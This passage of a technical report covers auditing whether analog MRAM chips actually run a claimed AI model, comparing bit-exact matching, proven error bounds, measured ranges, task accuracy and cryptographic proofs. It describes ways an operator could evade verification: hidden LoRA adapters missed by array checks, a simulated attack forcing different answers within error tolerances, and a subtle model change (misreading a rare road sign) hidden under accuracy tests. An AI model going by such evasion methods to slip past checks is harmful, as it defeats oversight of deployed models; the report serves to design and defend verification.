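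Some designers compensate for hardware errors by adding new weights and leaving the stored ones unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a pair of small matrices whose product adjusts a large weight matrix. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) and Li (2026) both use LoRA this way, keeping the original weights fixed in the analog arrays. Those arrays could then match the original model's file exactly, and an auditor who checked only them would miss the matrices that adapt the model to the chip.

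### Why two MRAM simulations disagree

Liu and colleagues simulated their digit classifier on crossbars with the roughly 10% variation they had measured across 100 MRAM devices. Over 20 simulated arrays, accuracy averaged 88%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. When they simulated only the 0.1% write noise of a single device, accuracy was 95.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. So variation between devices lowered accuracy by about 7 points.

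All 20 arrays held the same weights. Their spread of 3.2 points means the difference between two arrays has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so one chip at 85% and another at 91% could easily be running the same model.

Carletti and colleagues, by contrast, found no loss of accuracy at 5% variation. The results differ partly because Liu and colleagues' devices vary twice as much. By the formula from the previous section, a column with 64 active rows gives the wrong integer 60% of the time at 10% variation, compared with 30% at 5%. But Liu and colleagues still saw a "noticeable accuracy drop" at about 5%, so the size of the variation can't fully explain the difference.

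The rest probably comes from the circuits and the networks. Errors don't affect the output of Carletti and colleagues' comparators unless they change the sign of a column's result, and networks like theirs generally keep the first and last layers digital. The last layer matters most, since no later layer can absorb its errors. Liu and colleagues appear to have put every weight layer of their classifier on the simulated arrays. Neither group tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time. But the accuracy lost at 5% variation depends on more than the MRAM cells, so an auditor can't apply one network's figure to another.

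### Training a network to tolerate errors

Designers can recover much of the lost accuracy with noise-aware training, which adds random errors to the network while it learns. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this method for language models. Each training step adds random noise to the weights, typically 2% to 3% of the largest weight feeding the same output, measures how wrong the network's answers are with the noisy weights, and then updates the clean ones. The noise is different every time, so the network can't adapt to one particular pattern, and the same weights can work on many chips.

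A short calculation shows why this works. Let L(w) be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and let each weight have independent noise with standard deviation σ. For small σ, the average loss is approximately

L(w) + ½σ² × (sum of the second derivatives of L with respect to each weight)

The second derivatives measure how sharply the loss curves upward as a weight moves away from its current value. Training with noise therefore favours weights around which the loss is flat, even if the loss at those exact weights is slightly higher.

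Suppose the loss of a network with one weight has two minima. Near the first, the loss is 10d², where d is the weight's distance from the minimum. Near the second, it is 0.02 + d². The first is better under ordinary training because its loss reaches zero. With noise of 0.1 in the weight, the average loss is 0.10 at the first and 0.03 at the second, so the second is better under noise-aware training.

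*Noisy Machines* (2020) combined noise with distillation (training one network to imitate another's outputs), which let networks tolerate almost twice as much noise as in the best earlier results. Liu and colleagues gained up to 6 points by adding noise in training.

Kwon and colleagues had to go further because noise disrupted training in deep networks that replace negative numbers with zero. They first trained such a network without noise. Then they switched the first layer to tanh, retrained with noise in that layer, and froze its weights. They repeated this layer by layer until every layer used tanh. The finished network has different weights and a different activation function from the original. If the software score of 99.45% was measured on the original network, part of the gap comes from retraining and not from the hardware.

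Developers can also train a network while it runs on the actual chip. *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) reports that a digit classifier's accuracy fell from 98.10% in software to 92.13% on the analog chip BrainScaleS-2, and recovered to 98.01% after retraining on the chip. The new weights compensate for that chip's errors, so they would probably work less well on another chip.

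Noise-aware training should make similar models harder for an auditor to tell apart by their answers. Moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.10 in the first valley but by only 0.01 in the second, and a network trained to ignore accidental changes to its weights should also respond less to deliberate changes of the same size. This is an inference from how the training works, not a published measurement. Training with random noise makes the network insensitive to random changes, but fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever direction alters the model's behaviour, so even a small change may still have a clear effect.

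### Equal accuracy and equal answers

Two classifiers that each get 90 of 100 images right may be wrong about the same 10 images or about 10 different ones. In the second case they disagree on 20 images, although their accuracy is identical.

Accuracy alone limits how often two classifiers can disagree. If their accuracies are p and q, they disagree on at least |p − q| of the inputs and at most (1 − p) + (1 − q), because they agree whenever both are right. Samsung's chip and its software baseline must therefore have disagreed on between 1.83% and 2.93% of the digits. This range is wider for less accurate networks, so their accuracy reveals less about whether two chips give the same answers. For two of Liu and colleagues' arrays, each with 88% accuracy, the range is 0% to 24%.

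Direct measurements on analog chips are rare. Raghav and colleagues ran all 4,078 of their test images ten times on each of five chips. Each chip's average accuracy was between 0.84 and 2.18 percentage points below the software version's 98.65%, but only 90.3% of the images got the same answer as the software in every run on every chip. Any two chips therefore agreed with each other on at least 90.3% of the images. The other 9.7% got a different answer from the software at least once in 50 runs. A single run on one chip would show fewer differences, though at least as many as the gap in accuracy. A larger network, or one with less clear-cut inputs than these images of arrows, could behave quite differently.

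Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found the same problem in digital language models compressed to lower precision. Similar numbers of answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so accuracy stayed about the same even when users would have noticed a difference. Small margins probably explain this balance too. When a model is nearly undecided between two answers, its first choice is not much more likely to be right than its second, so switching to the second can correct a wrong answer or replace a right one.

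The probabilities behind an answer can also change without changing the answer. In *Attention Under Attack*, Rahman and Qian (2026) simulated language models on analog arrays with a fixed level of noise. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, DeBERTa's accuracy fell only from 91% to 89%. But its loss, which also depends on the probability it assigns to the correct answer, almost tripled, from 0.48 to 1.40. An auditor who can see the probabilities therefore has more evidence than one who sees only the chosen answers.

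### Language models

Experiments with language models have used other kinds of memory because MRAM processors are far too small for them. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* describes a model with 7.1 million weights running on an IBM chip with phase-change memory, which stores each weight as the degree to which a material has crystallized. The model's average accuracy over seven tasks was 1.8% below the digital reference, after noise-aware fine-tuning had raised it by 4.4%. Drift in the cells lowered accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, and recalibration reduced that loss to less than 1%. Liu and colleagues expect their type of MRAM to drift less, because only damage to the insulating film should change its conductance.

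Results for larger models vary widely. In Rahman and Qian's simulations, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B each lost 2.6 points on school science questions at medium noise. When the noise doubled, they lost 7.1 and 6.4 points. Karfakis and Gupta simulated the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 on resistive memory with 6-bit ADCs. The model's average score on four benchmarks fell from 74.4% to 27.0%, close to guessing, and their rotations brought it back to 72.2% without retraining.

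The assumed hardware explains at least part of the difference. Karfakis and Gupta gave each array one weight scale and one ADC range, while Rahman and Qian scaled every column separately. When Karfakis and Gupta reproduced the hardware settings of Büchel and colleagues, an unmodified Phi-3-mini still scored 72.9%. Karfakis and Gupta's rotations raised this to 78.4%, and the noise-aware version from Büchel and colleagues reached 79.7%.

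The errors also affect some parts of a language model more than others. Rahman and Qian found that noise did most damage in the layers that determine which earlier words the model attends to, and that the distortion of attention grew with depth. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) found that noise in the model's stored record of the text was most harmful for the first tokens and the most recent ones. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

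Errors can also spread through a long answer, because most language models write one token at a time and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. One flipped token can therefore change everything after it. If only 1% of tokens would flip, a 200-token answer has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of matching the reference throughout.

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, studied how these errors affect answers on a cluster of 16 analog flash chips, which did the main matrix multiplications while digital hardware did the rest. On a set of school maths problems, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, while that of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%. A diffusion model starts with blanks and fills in the highest-confidence tokens first, so it can put off an uncertain choice until more of the text is in place. To test whether this was the reason,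 the researchers forced a smaller diffusion model to fix a token either in the first round or eight rounds later. The delay cut the mismatch in what followed from 0.835 to 0.265.

An auditor who compares finished texts would therefore see large differences even if the chip were running the claimed model. The auditor can instead give the chip and the reference the same preceding text at every position and compare only the next token, a method called teacher forcing. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) used this method on 802 compressed or perturbed versions of digital models. At each position, the study measured whether the most likely token changed and how far the probabilities moved. It measured the second using the KL divergence, the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens, where p and q are the probabilities from the two models.

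The share of flipped tokens rose as a power of the square root of the KL divergence, but the share at a given divergence depended on the text. On maths problems, a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence, so the same average meant fewer flips than in ordinary prose. An auditor therefore needs to know what text the test used, as well as the average divergence, to work out how many tokens would change.

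## Deciding what counts as running the specified model

An auditor who has measured how far a chip deviates from its specification still has to decide how much deviation to accept. The strictest of four possible standards requires the chip's numbers to match the specification bit for bit. A second accepts any error below a limit that a chip programmed with the specified model provably cannot exceed. A third accepts errors within the range that such chips have shown in tests. The loosest requires only that the chip perform its task as well as the software version.

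Suppose a column should return 10 but returns 11. The chip fails the first standard. It passes the second if the proven limit is at least 1, and the third if honest chips are often off by 1 in such a column. Under the fourth, the auditor doesn't look at the column.

### Identical bits

Exact matching prevents the operator from passing off a changed model as rounding error. But even digital hardware often seems unable to meet this standard. Graphics processors (GPUs) can return slightly different numbers for the same query, because they split long sums into pieces and round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. For example, with rounding to three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010.

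Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that this order is usually predictable. Language models on Nvidia GPUs gave identical bits on every run as long as the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size (how many queries the GPU processes together) stayed the same. Different A100 cards from two cloud providers also gave the same results, because the chip's design fixes the order in which its circuits add.

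The exception was atomic operations, in which parts of the GPU add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. One compressed version of Qwen 3 8B gave different numbers on repeated runs with a routine that uses atomic operations, and identical numbers with a routine that doesn't. Cankaya says such routines are rare in current inference software.

The auditor doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each of the GPU's rounding steps. For one type of block in Qwen3-4B, its results matched those of four GPU types exactly. For the more complex attention block, it matched all 71 million values compared. Such a program is slow, but the auditor can check a random sample of records. If an operator misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

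This standard detects very small changes. Switching between two versions of Nvidia's CUDA software changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, so undeclared weights or a lower precision would also show up. The standard can't detect anything that doesn't change those values. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other queries in a batch never affected the first query's results, so a match for one answer doesn't show what else the GPU was computing.

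### Why analog chips can't match bit for bit

Cankaya's method works because two GPUs of the same type are interchangeable, but analog chips of the same type aren't, since their cells differ. In the earlier example with 5% device variation, a column with 64 active rows gave the wrong integer 30% of the time, and the errors would occur in different places on each chip.

The same chip may also give different results when it repeats a computation. Samsung's processor has 1,008 ADCs. If each independently repeated its previous reading with a probability of 99.9%, all of them would do so in only 36% of trials (0.999¹⁰⁰⁸). Software can make a GPU's results more repeatable by avoiding atomic operations, but no setting on an analog chip turns off read noise.

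Small analog arrays can come close to exact results. *Harnessing Intrinsic Noise in Memristor Hopfield Neural Networks for Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) describes simulated arrays of memristors, another type of resistive memory cell. In 32×32 arrays, the errors were small enough that every result rounded to the exact integer, but in 128×128 arrays some results did not. By the formula used earlier, an MRAM column with 5% variation would give about one wrong integer in 700,000 with three active rows, compared with one in 300 with eight. But activating only three rows gives up most of the speed that makes analog computing attractive. Designers who need exact results can instead use MRAM for digital in-memory computing, which the review *MRAM* describes as more precise but requiring extra circuits. An auditor could require that kind of chip's output to match the specified model's bit for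 bit.

Without exact matching, the operator also has to keep more data. Cankaya's auditor can compare hashes, which are short codes computed from the numbers. But changing a single bit produces an unrelated hash, so hashes can't show that 10.4 and 10.5 are close. To apply any tolerance, the auditor needs the numbers themselves.

### A proven bound

A proven bound never rejects an honest chip, and it doesn't depend on which chips someone happened to test. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, derive such bounds for GPUs from IEEE-754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Under that standard, the computed result of each basic operation equals the exact result times (1 + δ), where δ is at most u in size. For 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. Adding n numbers one after another therefore gives

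|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

For 1,000 numbers of size 1, the error is at most about 0.06. Reaching that limit requires every rounding error to be in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, a probabilistic version of the bound replaces n − 1 with roughly 4√(n − 1). The error is then at most about 0.0075, with a probability of at least 99.9%.

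Bounds carried through a whole network would become too wide to be useful, so TAO applies them to one operation at a time. When a challenger disputes an answer, the challenger and the operator compare intermediate results to narrow their disagreement down to a single operation. If the operator's result lies outside the bound, the operator loses. If it lies inside, a committee can rerun the operation and check whether its result differs from the operator's by more than a tighter, measured threshold. To set these thresholds, Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of GPU with 50 inputs, recorded the largest differences between any two GPUs, and tripled them. For the two transformer models they examined, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

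They then tested both kinds of limit by simulating an attack. The simulated operator knew the model and the limits, and altered intermediate values to force a different answer while keeping every alteration within the limit. The table gives the attack's highest success rate for any group of target answers.

| Limit on each operation | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
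| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Measured threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured thresholds stopped every attack even when the researchers made them three times looser, and none of 1,000 honest runs triggered a dispute. A theoretical bound can be correct and still leave room to change a model's answers. But Yao and colleagues expect cruder cheating, such as swapping the model or lowering its precision without declaring it, to produce deviations far outside even the theoretical bounds.

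### What could replace IEEE-754

IEEE-754 limits the error of every operation on every processor that follows it. Analog arrays have no equivalent, so the manufacturer would have to guarantee limits for the physical parts: how far any cell's conductance can stray, how much voltage the wires can lose, and how far off an ADC can be, all over a stated range of temperatures. If no cell strays by more than a fraction ε, the bound for a column would be:

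|column current − ideal current| ≤ ε × (sum of the ideal cell currents) + limits for wires, ADC and noise

Even the first term can be too large to be useful. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees that every cell is within 15% of its target, which is three standard deviations at 5% variation. For a column with 64 active rows and half the cells in each state, the first term is about 10 units of output, while the typical error is 0.48 units. If each cell is equally likely to be on or off, the correct sum is usually within a few units of 32. A broken column that always returned 32 would therefore stay within the bound about 99% of the time.

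A probabilistic bound of four standard deviations would be only 1.9 units, but it would fail if the cells shared an error, such as one caused by temperature.

The guarantee would also have to cover every cell. Carletti and colleagues left short-circuited junctions out of their simulations because an industrial process should produce only a few per million, and designers can bypass those with spare cells. Samsung's chip uses 16 junctions for each weight, about 16.5 million in total, so one short circuit per million would mean about 17 per chip. The manufacturer would have to find all of them before it could guarantee a bound.

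Noise is harder to limit, because a normal distribution has no maximum. *Closed-Form Optimal Weight Splitting for Matrix-Vector Multiply on Noisy In-Memory Accelerators* (Aktukmak and Roberts, 2026) contrasts the rounding errors of digital hardware, which can be bounded, with the partly random errors of a crossbar. The paper studies a design that splits each weight between two 4-bit cells, one of which counts b times as much as the other. Its formula for the average squared error, relative to the signal, has one term for noise and one for rounding. With noise at 2% of the signal and b = 5, the noise term is 0.0026 and the rounding term is 0.0004. By this formula, a bound on rounding alone would cover only about a seventh of the average squared error.

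Aktukmak and Roberts also conclude that the noise figure needs calibrating for each device and workload, because it combines the effects of cells, wires, converters and typical inputs. The bound for an analog array would therefore come from a manufacturer's guarantee backed by measurements, and it would hold with a stated probability instead of always.

### A measured range

If the limits depend on measurement anyway, the auditor can measure the chip's output directly. A measured range includes the effects of every hardware flaw, even those nobody has modelled, and the attacks on TAO suggest it can be much harder to exploit than a theoretical bound. But its reliability depends on which chips and inputs were measured. Yao and colleagues warn that new devices or software may push honest results outside the old thresholds, which then need updating. A new type of GPU can cause this, but with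 analog hardware each individual chip is in effect a new device.

The auditor can take the range from many chips of the same type or from earlier measurements of the chip being checked. In the column with 64 active rows, errors across many chips have a standard deviation of 0.48 units. Flipping one stored bit changes the sum by 1 unit when its row is active, so a range of three standard deviations, or ±1.4 units, would usually hide the change. Repeated readings of the same cells vary by only about 0.01 units before the ADC adds its own noise, so a change of 1 unit would stand out against a trusted record of that chip.

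Some evidence suggests that such a chip record could be precise. In *Adapting magnetoresistive memory devices for accurate and on-chip-training-free in-memory computing*, Xiao, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested more than a million mass-produced magnetic tunnel junctions and found very little variation between cycles. The converters may limit precision more than the junctions do, because the steps of Samsung's ADCs are so coarse that a single flipped weight would often leave the reading unchanged.

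Matching a chip's record shows only that the chip still behaves as it did when the record was made. If the chip already held the wrong model at that time, every later test will still match the record. The auditor therefore has to either compare the first measurements with the digital specification, using the wider range because it is the only one available for that comparison, or measure the chip with known test weights before the operator loads the model.

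How the auditor combines the readings also matters. After calibration, 95% of the errors on Samsung's chip are within 1 LSB. The chip has 8,064 columns, so a single reading of each could include about 400 larger errors, and a rule against any error above 1 LSB would reject a chip running the specified model. TAO avoids this problem by checking the whole distribution of errors, requiring the median, the 90th percentile and other percentiles each to stay below a threshold. An auditor could do the same for an analog array, but a change confined to a few columns might barely move the percentiles, so the auditor should also compare each column with its own record.

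### Equal performance on a task

The fourth standard tests what a buyer usually cares about, and the auditor can apply it without access to the chip's internals. It tolerates harmless differences, such as calibrated biases or rearranged weights, that would appear as mismatches in a comparison with the weight file. Chip designers already use it. *A Fully Row/Column-Parallel MRAM in-Memory Computing Macro* reports 90.25% accuracy on a test with 10 image classes and 71.08% on one with 100, and calls both "equivalent to ideal software accuracy".

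A performance test would catch a badly damaged or miscalibrated chip, such as Samsung's chip without its layer correction. But two classifiers with the same accuracy can give different answers. If both are right on 71.08% of images, they could still disagree on up to 58%. In some of Carletti and colleagues' simulations, the network scored higher with hardware errors than without them, although it no longer computed the specified function. Xiao and colleagues reached software accuracy by adjusting a network's parameters to suit the hardware, so a chip can pass the test with different parameters from the original.

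The most serious gap in an accuracy test is that it can miss small, deliberate changes to the model. If someone alters a classifier to misread one rare kind of road sign, which makes up 10 of 10,000 test images, its accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. At 90.25% accuracy, the sampling error of such a test is about 0.3 points, so the auditor would not notice the drop.

### What cryptographic proofs establish

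A cryptographic proof lets an auditor check that a calculation is correct without repeating it. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without listing them. For each answer, the operator then proves that those weights, applied to the input under stated rules of arithmetic, produce that answer. Some proofs also keep the weights secret, which suits companies that won't show their models to an auditor.

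These proofs are slow to produce for large models. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a calculation by Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces. The operator commits to the values passing between all the pieces before learning which ones it must prove. Proving five pieces took 1,259 seconds, and checking the proof took 46.3 seconds. The five were the first and last pieces and three chosen at random from the other 161, so a single false piece in the middle had only a 1.9% chance of being chosen. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits.

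The proof also applies to a replay of the model in integer arithmetic, which is not quite the model people use. In Lim and Yong's tests, the integer version chose the same next token as the floating-point version at about 85% of 334,705 positions. They state that proving the replay is not evidence that the original model ran earlier.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) brings the proof closer to the real run. The operator records numbers from the floating-point calculation while serving the answer, and the proof allows a rounding tolerance for each operation. The proof shows that the operator has a valid record of the calculation, but not which GPU did the work. Song argues that this is enough to deter an operator who cheats to save money, because creating a valid record afterwards costs at least as much as running the model honestly. But an operator with something to hide may be willing to pay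 for a digital replay, so the argument doesn't help an auditor who wants to know what a particular analog chip did.

With the faulty amplifier, the 2×2 crossbar returned 17 and 16 for the input (5, 2) instead of 17 and 18. The operator can run the model on an ordinary computer and produce a valid proof that the outputs should be 17 and 18, but that proof describes a calculation the chip did not do. An exact proof that the model gives the chip's actual outputs is impossible, as it would be for a working chip with ordinary analog errors.

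A proof could include an analog tolerance, much as Song's includes one for rounding. The tolerance would still have to come from measurements, and the operator could invent readings that fit it, so the auditor would need to get the readings from the chip by a route the operator can't alter. With such a route, the operator could also prove what the secret model should output, and the auditor could compare that value with the chip's reading without seeing the weights.

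### Matching the standards to the claims

Before testing, the two parties need to agree on what happens if a chip fails. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* lists three explanations when a rerun doesn't reproduce an output: the operator gave false information about the setup, something malfunctioned, or the computation was not the one claimed. Audits won't deter operators who can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse if auditors treat every fault as cheating. Analog chips make the cause of a failure harder to identify because they produce unusual readings even when they work properly. A single out-of-range reading should therefore lead to more tests rather than an accusation.

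The storage claim can meet the strictest standard because an MRAM cell holds only two states. If the auditor can read cells one at a time, a threshold halfway between the two conductances would misread fewer than one cell in a billion at 5% variation and a TMR of 170%. The difficulties described above arise when the chip adds the outputs of many cells. For the identity claim, accuracy alone is too weak a test, but statistical tests on individual answers can check whether the model's behaviour falls within a measured range.

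| Claim | Standard an analog MRAM chip can meet | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Storage: the chip holds the specified weights | Identical bits, apart from an agreed number of failed writes | The auditor can read single cells and knows how weights map to them |
| Computation: the chip computes what the weights specify | Error within a measured range, preferably from that chip's own record | The auditor trusts the record and has checked it against the specification |
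| Identity: the answers people receive come from the model | Answers within a range measured on honest chips | The auditor also has evidence that the answers came from the inspected chip |

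## Checking the stored weights and the arrays

An auditor with physical access to the chip can test the storage claim by reading the cells one at a time, as in ordinary memory, and comparing the bits with the weight file. The auditor can also test the computation claim by feeding known inputs to whole arrays and working out from the outputs which weights the arrays are effectively using.

### Reading the cells as memory

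The auditor works out which bits the chip should hold from the digital specification and the rule that maps weights to cells. The auditor then compares each cell's current with a threshold to get its bit, puts the bits in the same order as the expected ones, and hashes them with a standard function such as SHA-256. If this hash equals the hash of the expected bits, the chip has returned exactly the expected bits.

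This works for one-bit MRAM because the two states are far apart compared with the variation within each. *Few-Shot Testing* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2024) models the conductances of STT-MRAM cells in the same state as a normal distribution. If an "on" cell conducts 1 and the TMR is 170%, an "off" cell conducts 0.370 and the midpoint is 0.685. At 5% variation, the midpoint is 6.3 standard deviations below the average "on" cell and 17 above the average "off" cell. Only about one "on" cell in 6.5 billion would fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. A chip with 16.5 million junctions, like Samsung's, would have about a 1-in-800 chance of containing such a cell.

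Real chips will probably do worse, because a normal distribution doesn't account for defects. A short-circuited junction always reads as "on", and one wrong bit changes the whole hash. The auditor therefore needs either a list of defective cells to skip or the expected bits to count mismatches against.

Larger variation also makes counting necessary. At the 10% variation that Liu and colleagues measured, the midpoint is only 3.1 standard deviations from the average "on" cell, and the auditor would misread nearly 7,000 of the 16.5 million cells. Lowering the threshold from the midpoint of 0.685 to 0.54 would reduce that to about 36, because "off" cells vary less in absolute terms. A hash check would still fail with that many errors, but a count can easily allow for them.

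Cells with more levels are much harder to read exactly. *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2023) describes two ways to store an 8-bit weight. STT-MRAM needs eight one-bit cells, while a memory such as RRAM can hold the sign in one cell and the size in another with 128 levels. If those levels are evenly spaced and the top one has a standard deviation of 5%, that deviation covers about six levels. Even with four levels between 0.370 and 1, about 2% of the cells at the top level would read as the level below. Manufacturers can reduce such errors by reading each cell after writing it and correcting the value, but if even a few cells are still misread, the hash will not match.

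### Parts of the computation outside the stored bits

Matching bits show that the chip can return the right weights, but not that it computes with them correctly. The chip uses one path to read a single cell and another to add the currents of 128 cells, so the bits can match even if the compute path is faulty. A fault in the read path can also make correct cells look wrong. The auditor can test the read path by writing a random pattern to spare cells and reading it back, though this shows only that the path works for those cells.

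Reading a cell as a bit also discards its analog error. A cell that conducts 1.1 instead of 1 reads as "on" but still adds 10% too much current to every sum. In *Device Variation Effects on Neural Network Inference Accuracy*, Wang, Park and Lu therefore treat each programmed chip as a different model. They simulated 40 programming sessions for each setting and suggest judging a design by its better results, because an operator can rewrite a chip until it performs well. For many memories, rewriting would make earlier measurements of the chip useless. This should be less of a problem for MRAM, because Carletti and colleagues found that a cell's resistance returned to within about 0.1% after each write.

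The calibration settings, which on Samsung's processor include altered bias values, need a separate check. They legitimately differ from chip to chip, so the auditor can't compare them with a single file. The auditor can instead record them, check that each lies within a plausible range, and repeat the calibration to see whether it gives similar values.

If an ADC's reference level is 5% too high, every reading from that converter comes out about 5% too low, as if all the weights in its columns had shrunk. *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune* (2021) describes chips that each have their own pattern of ADC offsets, which distorts the sums. The paper's method retrains a network using one chip's outputs and then writes the new weights to that chip. Two chips treated this way would hold different bits even if both started from the same model,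 so the auditor would need a separate specification for each.

The remaining digital parts are easier to check because the auditor can hash the weights of any digital layers and the chip's control program, as on any other processor.

### Estimating the effective weights

Measuring an array tests the cells, wires and converters together. Suppose the 2×2 crossbar again has a cell that conducts 4.2 microsiemens instead of 4. The second column's output, before the ADC rounds it, is 10.4 for the input (1, 2) and 6.2 for (1, 1). The difference between them is the second weight, 4.2, and subtracting that from 6.2 gives the first, 2. Two readings are enough to find two weights if there is no noise.

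With noise, the auditor takes many more readings than there are weights and finds the weights that fit them best. If x is an input, y the column's reading and w the column's weights, the least-squares estimate is the w that minimizes

sum over all readings of (y − w·x)²

The solution is w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where each row of X is one input and y is now the list of all the readings. Appending a constant 1 to every input lets the fit also estimate the converter's offset as an extra weight.

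The choice of inputs affects how precisely an auditor can estimate the weights. Suppose each reading has independent noise with standard deviation σ, and the auditor takes m readings of a column with N rows. Switching on one row at a time gives each weight only m/N readings, so its estimate has a standard deviation of σ√(N/m). If the auditor instead applies random inputs of +1 or −1 to all the rows, every reading contains information about every weight, and the standard deviation is about σ/√m. With 128 rows, the second method is about 11 times more precise for the same number of readings.

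More readings reduce the read noise but not the device variation, so the estimate for the faulty cell approaches 4.2 instead of the specified 4. Even a perfect measurement of a chip loaded with the correct weights will therefore differ from the weight file by the full 5% variation.

### Measuring one cell with a coarse converter

A 4-bit ADC is too coarse to show a single cell directly. In a 128-row column on Samsung's processor, each code covers about eight possible sums, so flipping one weight moves the sum by an eighth of a code and usually doesn't change the reading.

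One solution is to choose an input whose sum lies just above a threshold between two codes. The auditor can find one by changing inputs one at a time until the code changes. The auditor then reverses the sign of a single input. The code drops if that row's product was +1, because the sum falls, and stays the same if it was −1, because the sum rises. One reading is then enough to determine each weight's sign, as long as the noise is small compared with the gap between neighbouring sums.

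Larger noise can help, because averaging then recovers the fraction of a code lost to rounding. With noise of half a code, averaging about 530 readings would measure the sum to within 0.025 codes, a fifth of the effect of one flipped weight. But those readings cover only one input pattern, and the auditor would have to repeat them for every weight.

Random inputs are more efficient because they vary the sum as noise would. If each product is +1 or −1 and each converter code is 16 units wide, the rounding error behaves roughly like random noise with a standard deviation of 16/√12, or 4.6 units. With 530 random inputs, the least-squares estimate of each weight has a standard deviation of 0.2, which is small enough to tell +1 from −1 for all 128 weights at once. Measuring every weight to within 0.01 would take about 210,000 inputs. That is feasible on a fast chip, but the calculation assumes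 that the converter's steps are even and nothing drifts during the test.

### Different inputs give different weights

The estimated weights also depend on the inputs, as Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2025) show in *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks*. Their chip has a 16×16 array of floating-gate cells, which store weights as trapped electric charge. Each input is a pulse whose length represents a number. They estimated the same cells' weights from four sets of inputs and got different weights each time: one row switched on at a time, all rows but one switched on, 512 random inputs, and 512 small images of handwritten digits.

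To see which of the four sets of weights described the chip best, they used each set to predict the chip's outputs for 512 new digit images and compared the predictions with measurements. Their signal-to-error ratio is the typical size of the predicted output divided by the typical size of the error, after correcting for any overall scaling. The ratio was 25.6 for weights estimated from random inputs (an error of about 3.9% of the signal) and 32.6 for weights estimated from digit images (about 3.1%), the highest of the four.

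The weights changed because the cells affected one another. Switching on two neighbouring rows together produced less current than the sum of their separate currents, and the shortfall was largest where the rows were physically closest. The amplifier at the foot of each column also failed to hold its voltage steady when the total current was large. When Filippeschi and colleagues included both effects in the model they fitted to the readings, the ratio for digit images rose to 67.1, an error of about 1.5%. They conclude that a cell's "true" weight depends on the measurement context.

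MRAM cells have no floating gates, so they should not have the same interference between rows, but the voltage drop along the wires has a similar effect. The 64-cell column in the earlier example lost about 0.6% of its current with every row on, while a single "on" cell measured alone would lose at most 0.04%. An auditor who measured the cells one by one would therefore slightly overestimate the weights the chip uses under load.

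The auditor can look for such effects by predicting the arrays' outputs from measurements of single cells. *Layer Ensemble Averaging for Improving Memristor-Based Artificial Neural Network Performance* (2024) describes this test on arrays of memristors. The researchers mapped the conductance of every device, calculated the total currents that a random set of voltages should produce, and found that the measured currents agreed very well with the calculated ones. On an MRAM chip, close agreement would suggest that the cells the auditor read are the ones doing the computation, and a consistent gap would suggest that the wires or converters are causing it.

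The test's specification should therefore include the inputs. Inputs like those the chip will receive in use give the most relevant weights, but they may leave some weights poorly measured. If a row corresponds to an image corner that is always black, its input is always zero and the readings contain no information about its weights. Adding some random inputs would cover those rows.

### How small a change the estimates can reveal

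A crossbar with 128 rows and 64 columns has 8,192 weights. Suppose these can take any value, as in a multi-level memory, and have a typical (root-mean-square) size of 1. Their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) is then √8,192, or about 90.5. Suppose also that after the auditor has averaged away the read noise, each effective weight still differs from its specified value by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05.

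The easier task is to test for a particular alternative, such as an earlier version of the same model whose weights the auditor also has. Let the norm of the difference between the two versions be 1% of the norm of the weights, or 0.905. If this difference is spread evenly, each weight changes by only 0.01, a fifth of the typical error, so no single weight reveals which version is on the chip. But the auditor knows the direction in which every weight should have moved and can combine all the small differences into one score:

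score = sum of dᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) / norm of d

Here w is the claimed version, v is the estimate from the chip, and d is the alternative minus the claimed version. The score averages 0 if the chip holds the claimed version and 0.905 if it holds the alternative. Its standard deviation is 0.05 in both cases, the same as the error of one weight, because the score is divided by the norm of d. The two versions are about 0.905/0.05 = 18 standard deviations apart, so the auditor will practically never confuse them.

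When the auditor doesn't know what the change might be, there is no direction to test, and the natural measure is the total squared error:

T = sum of ((vᵢ − wᵢ) / 0.05)²

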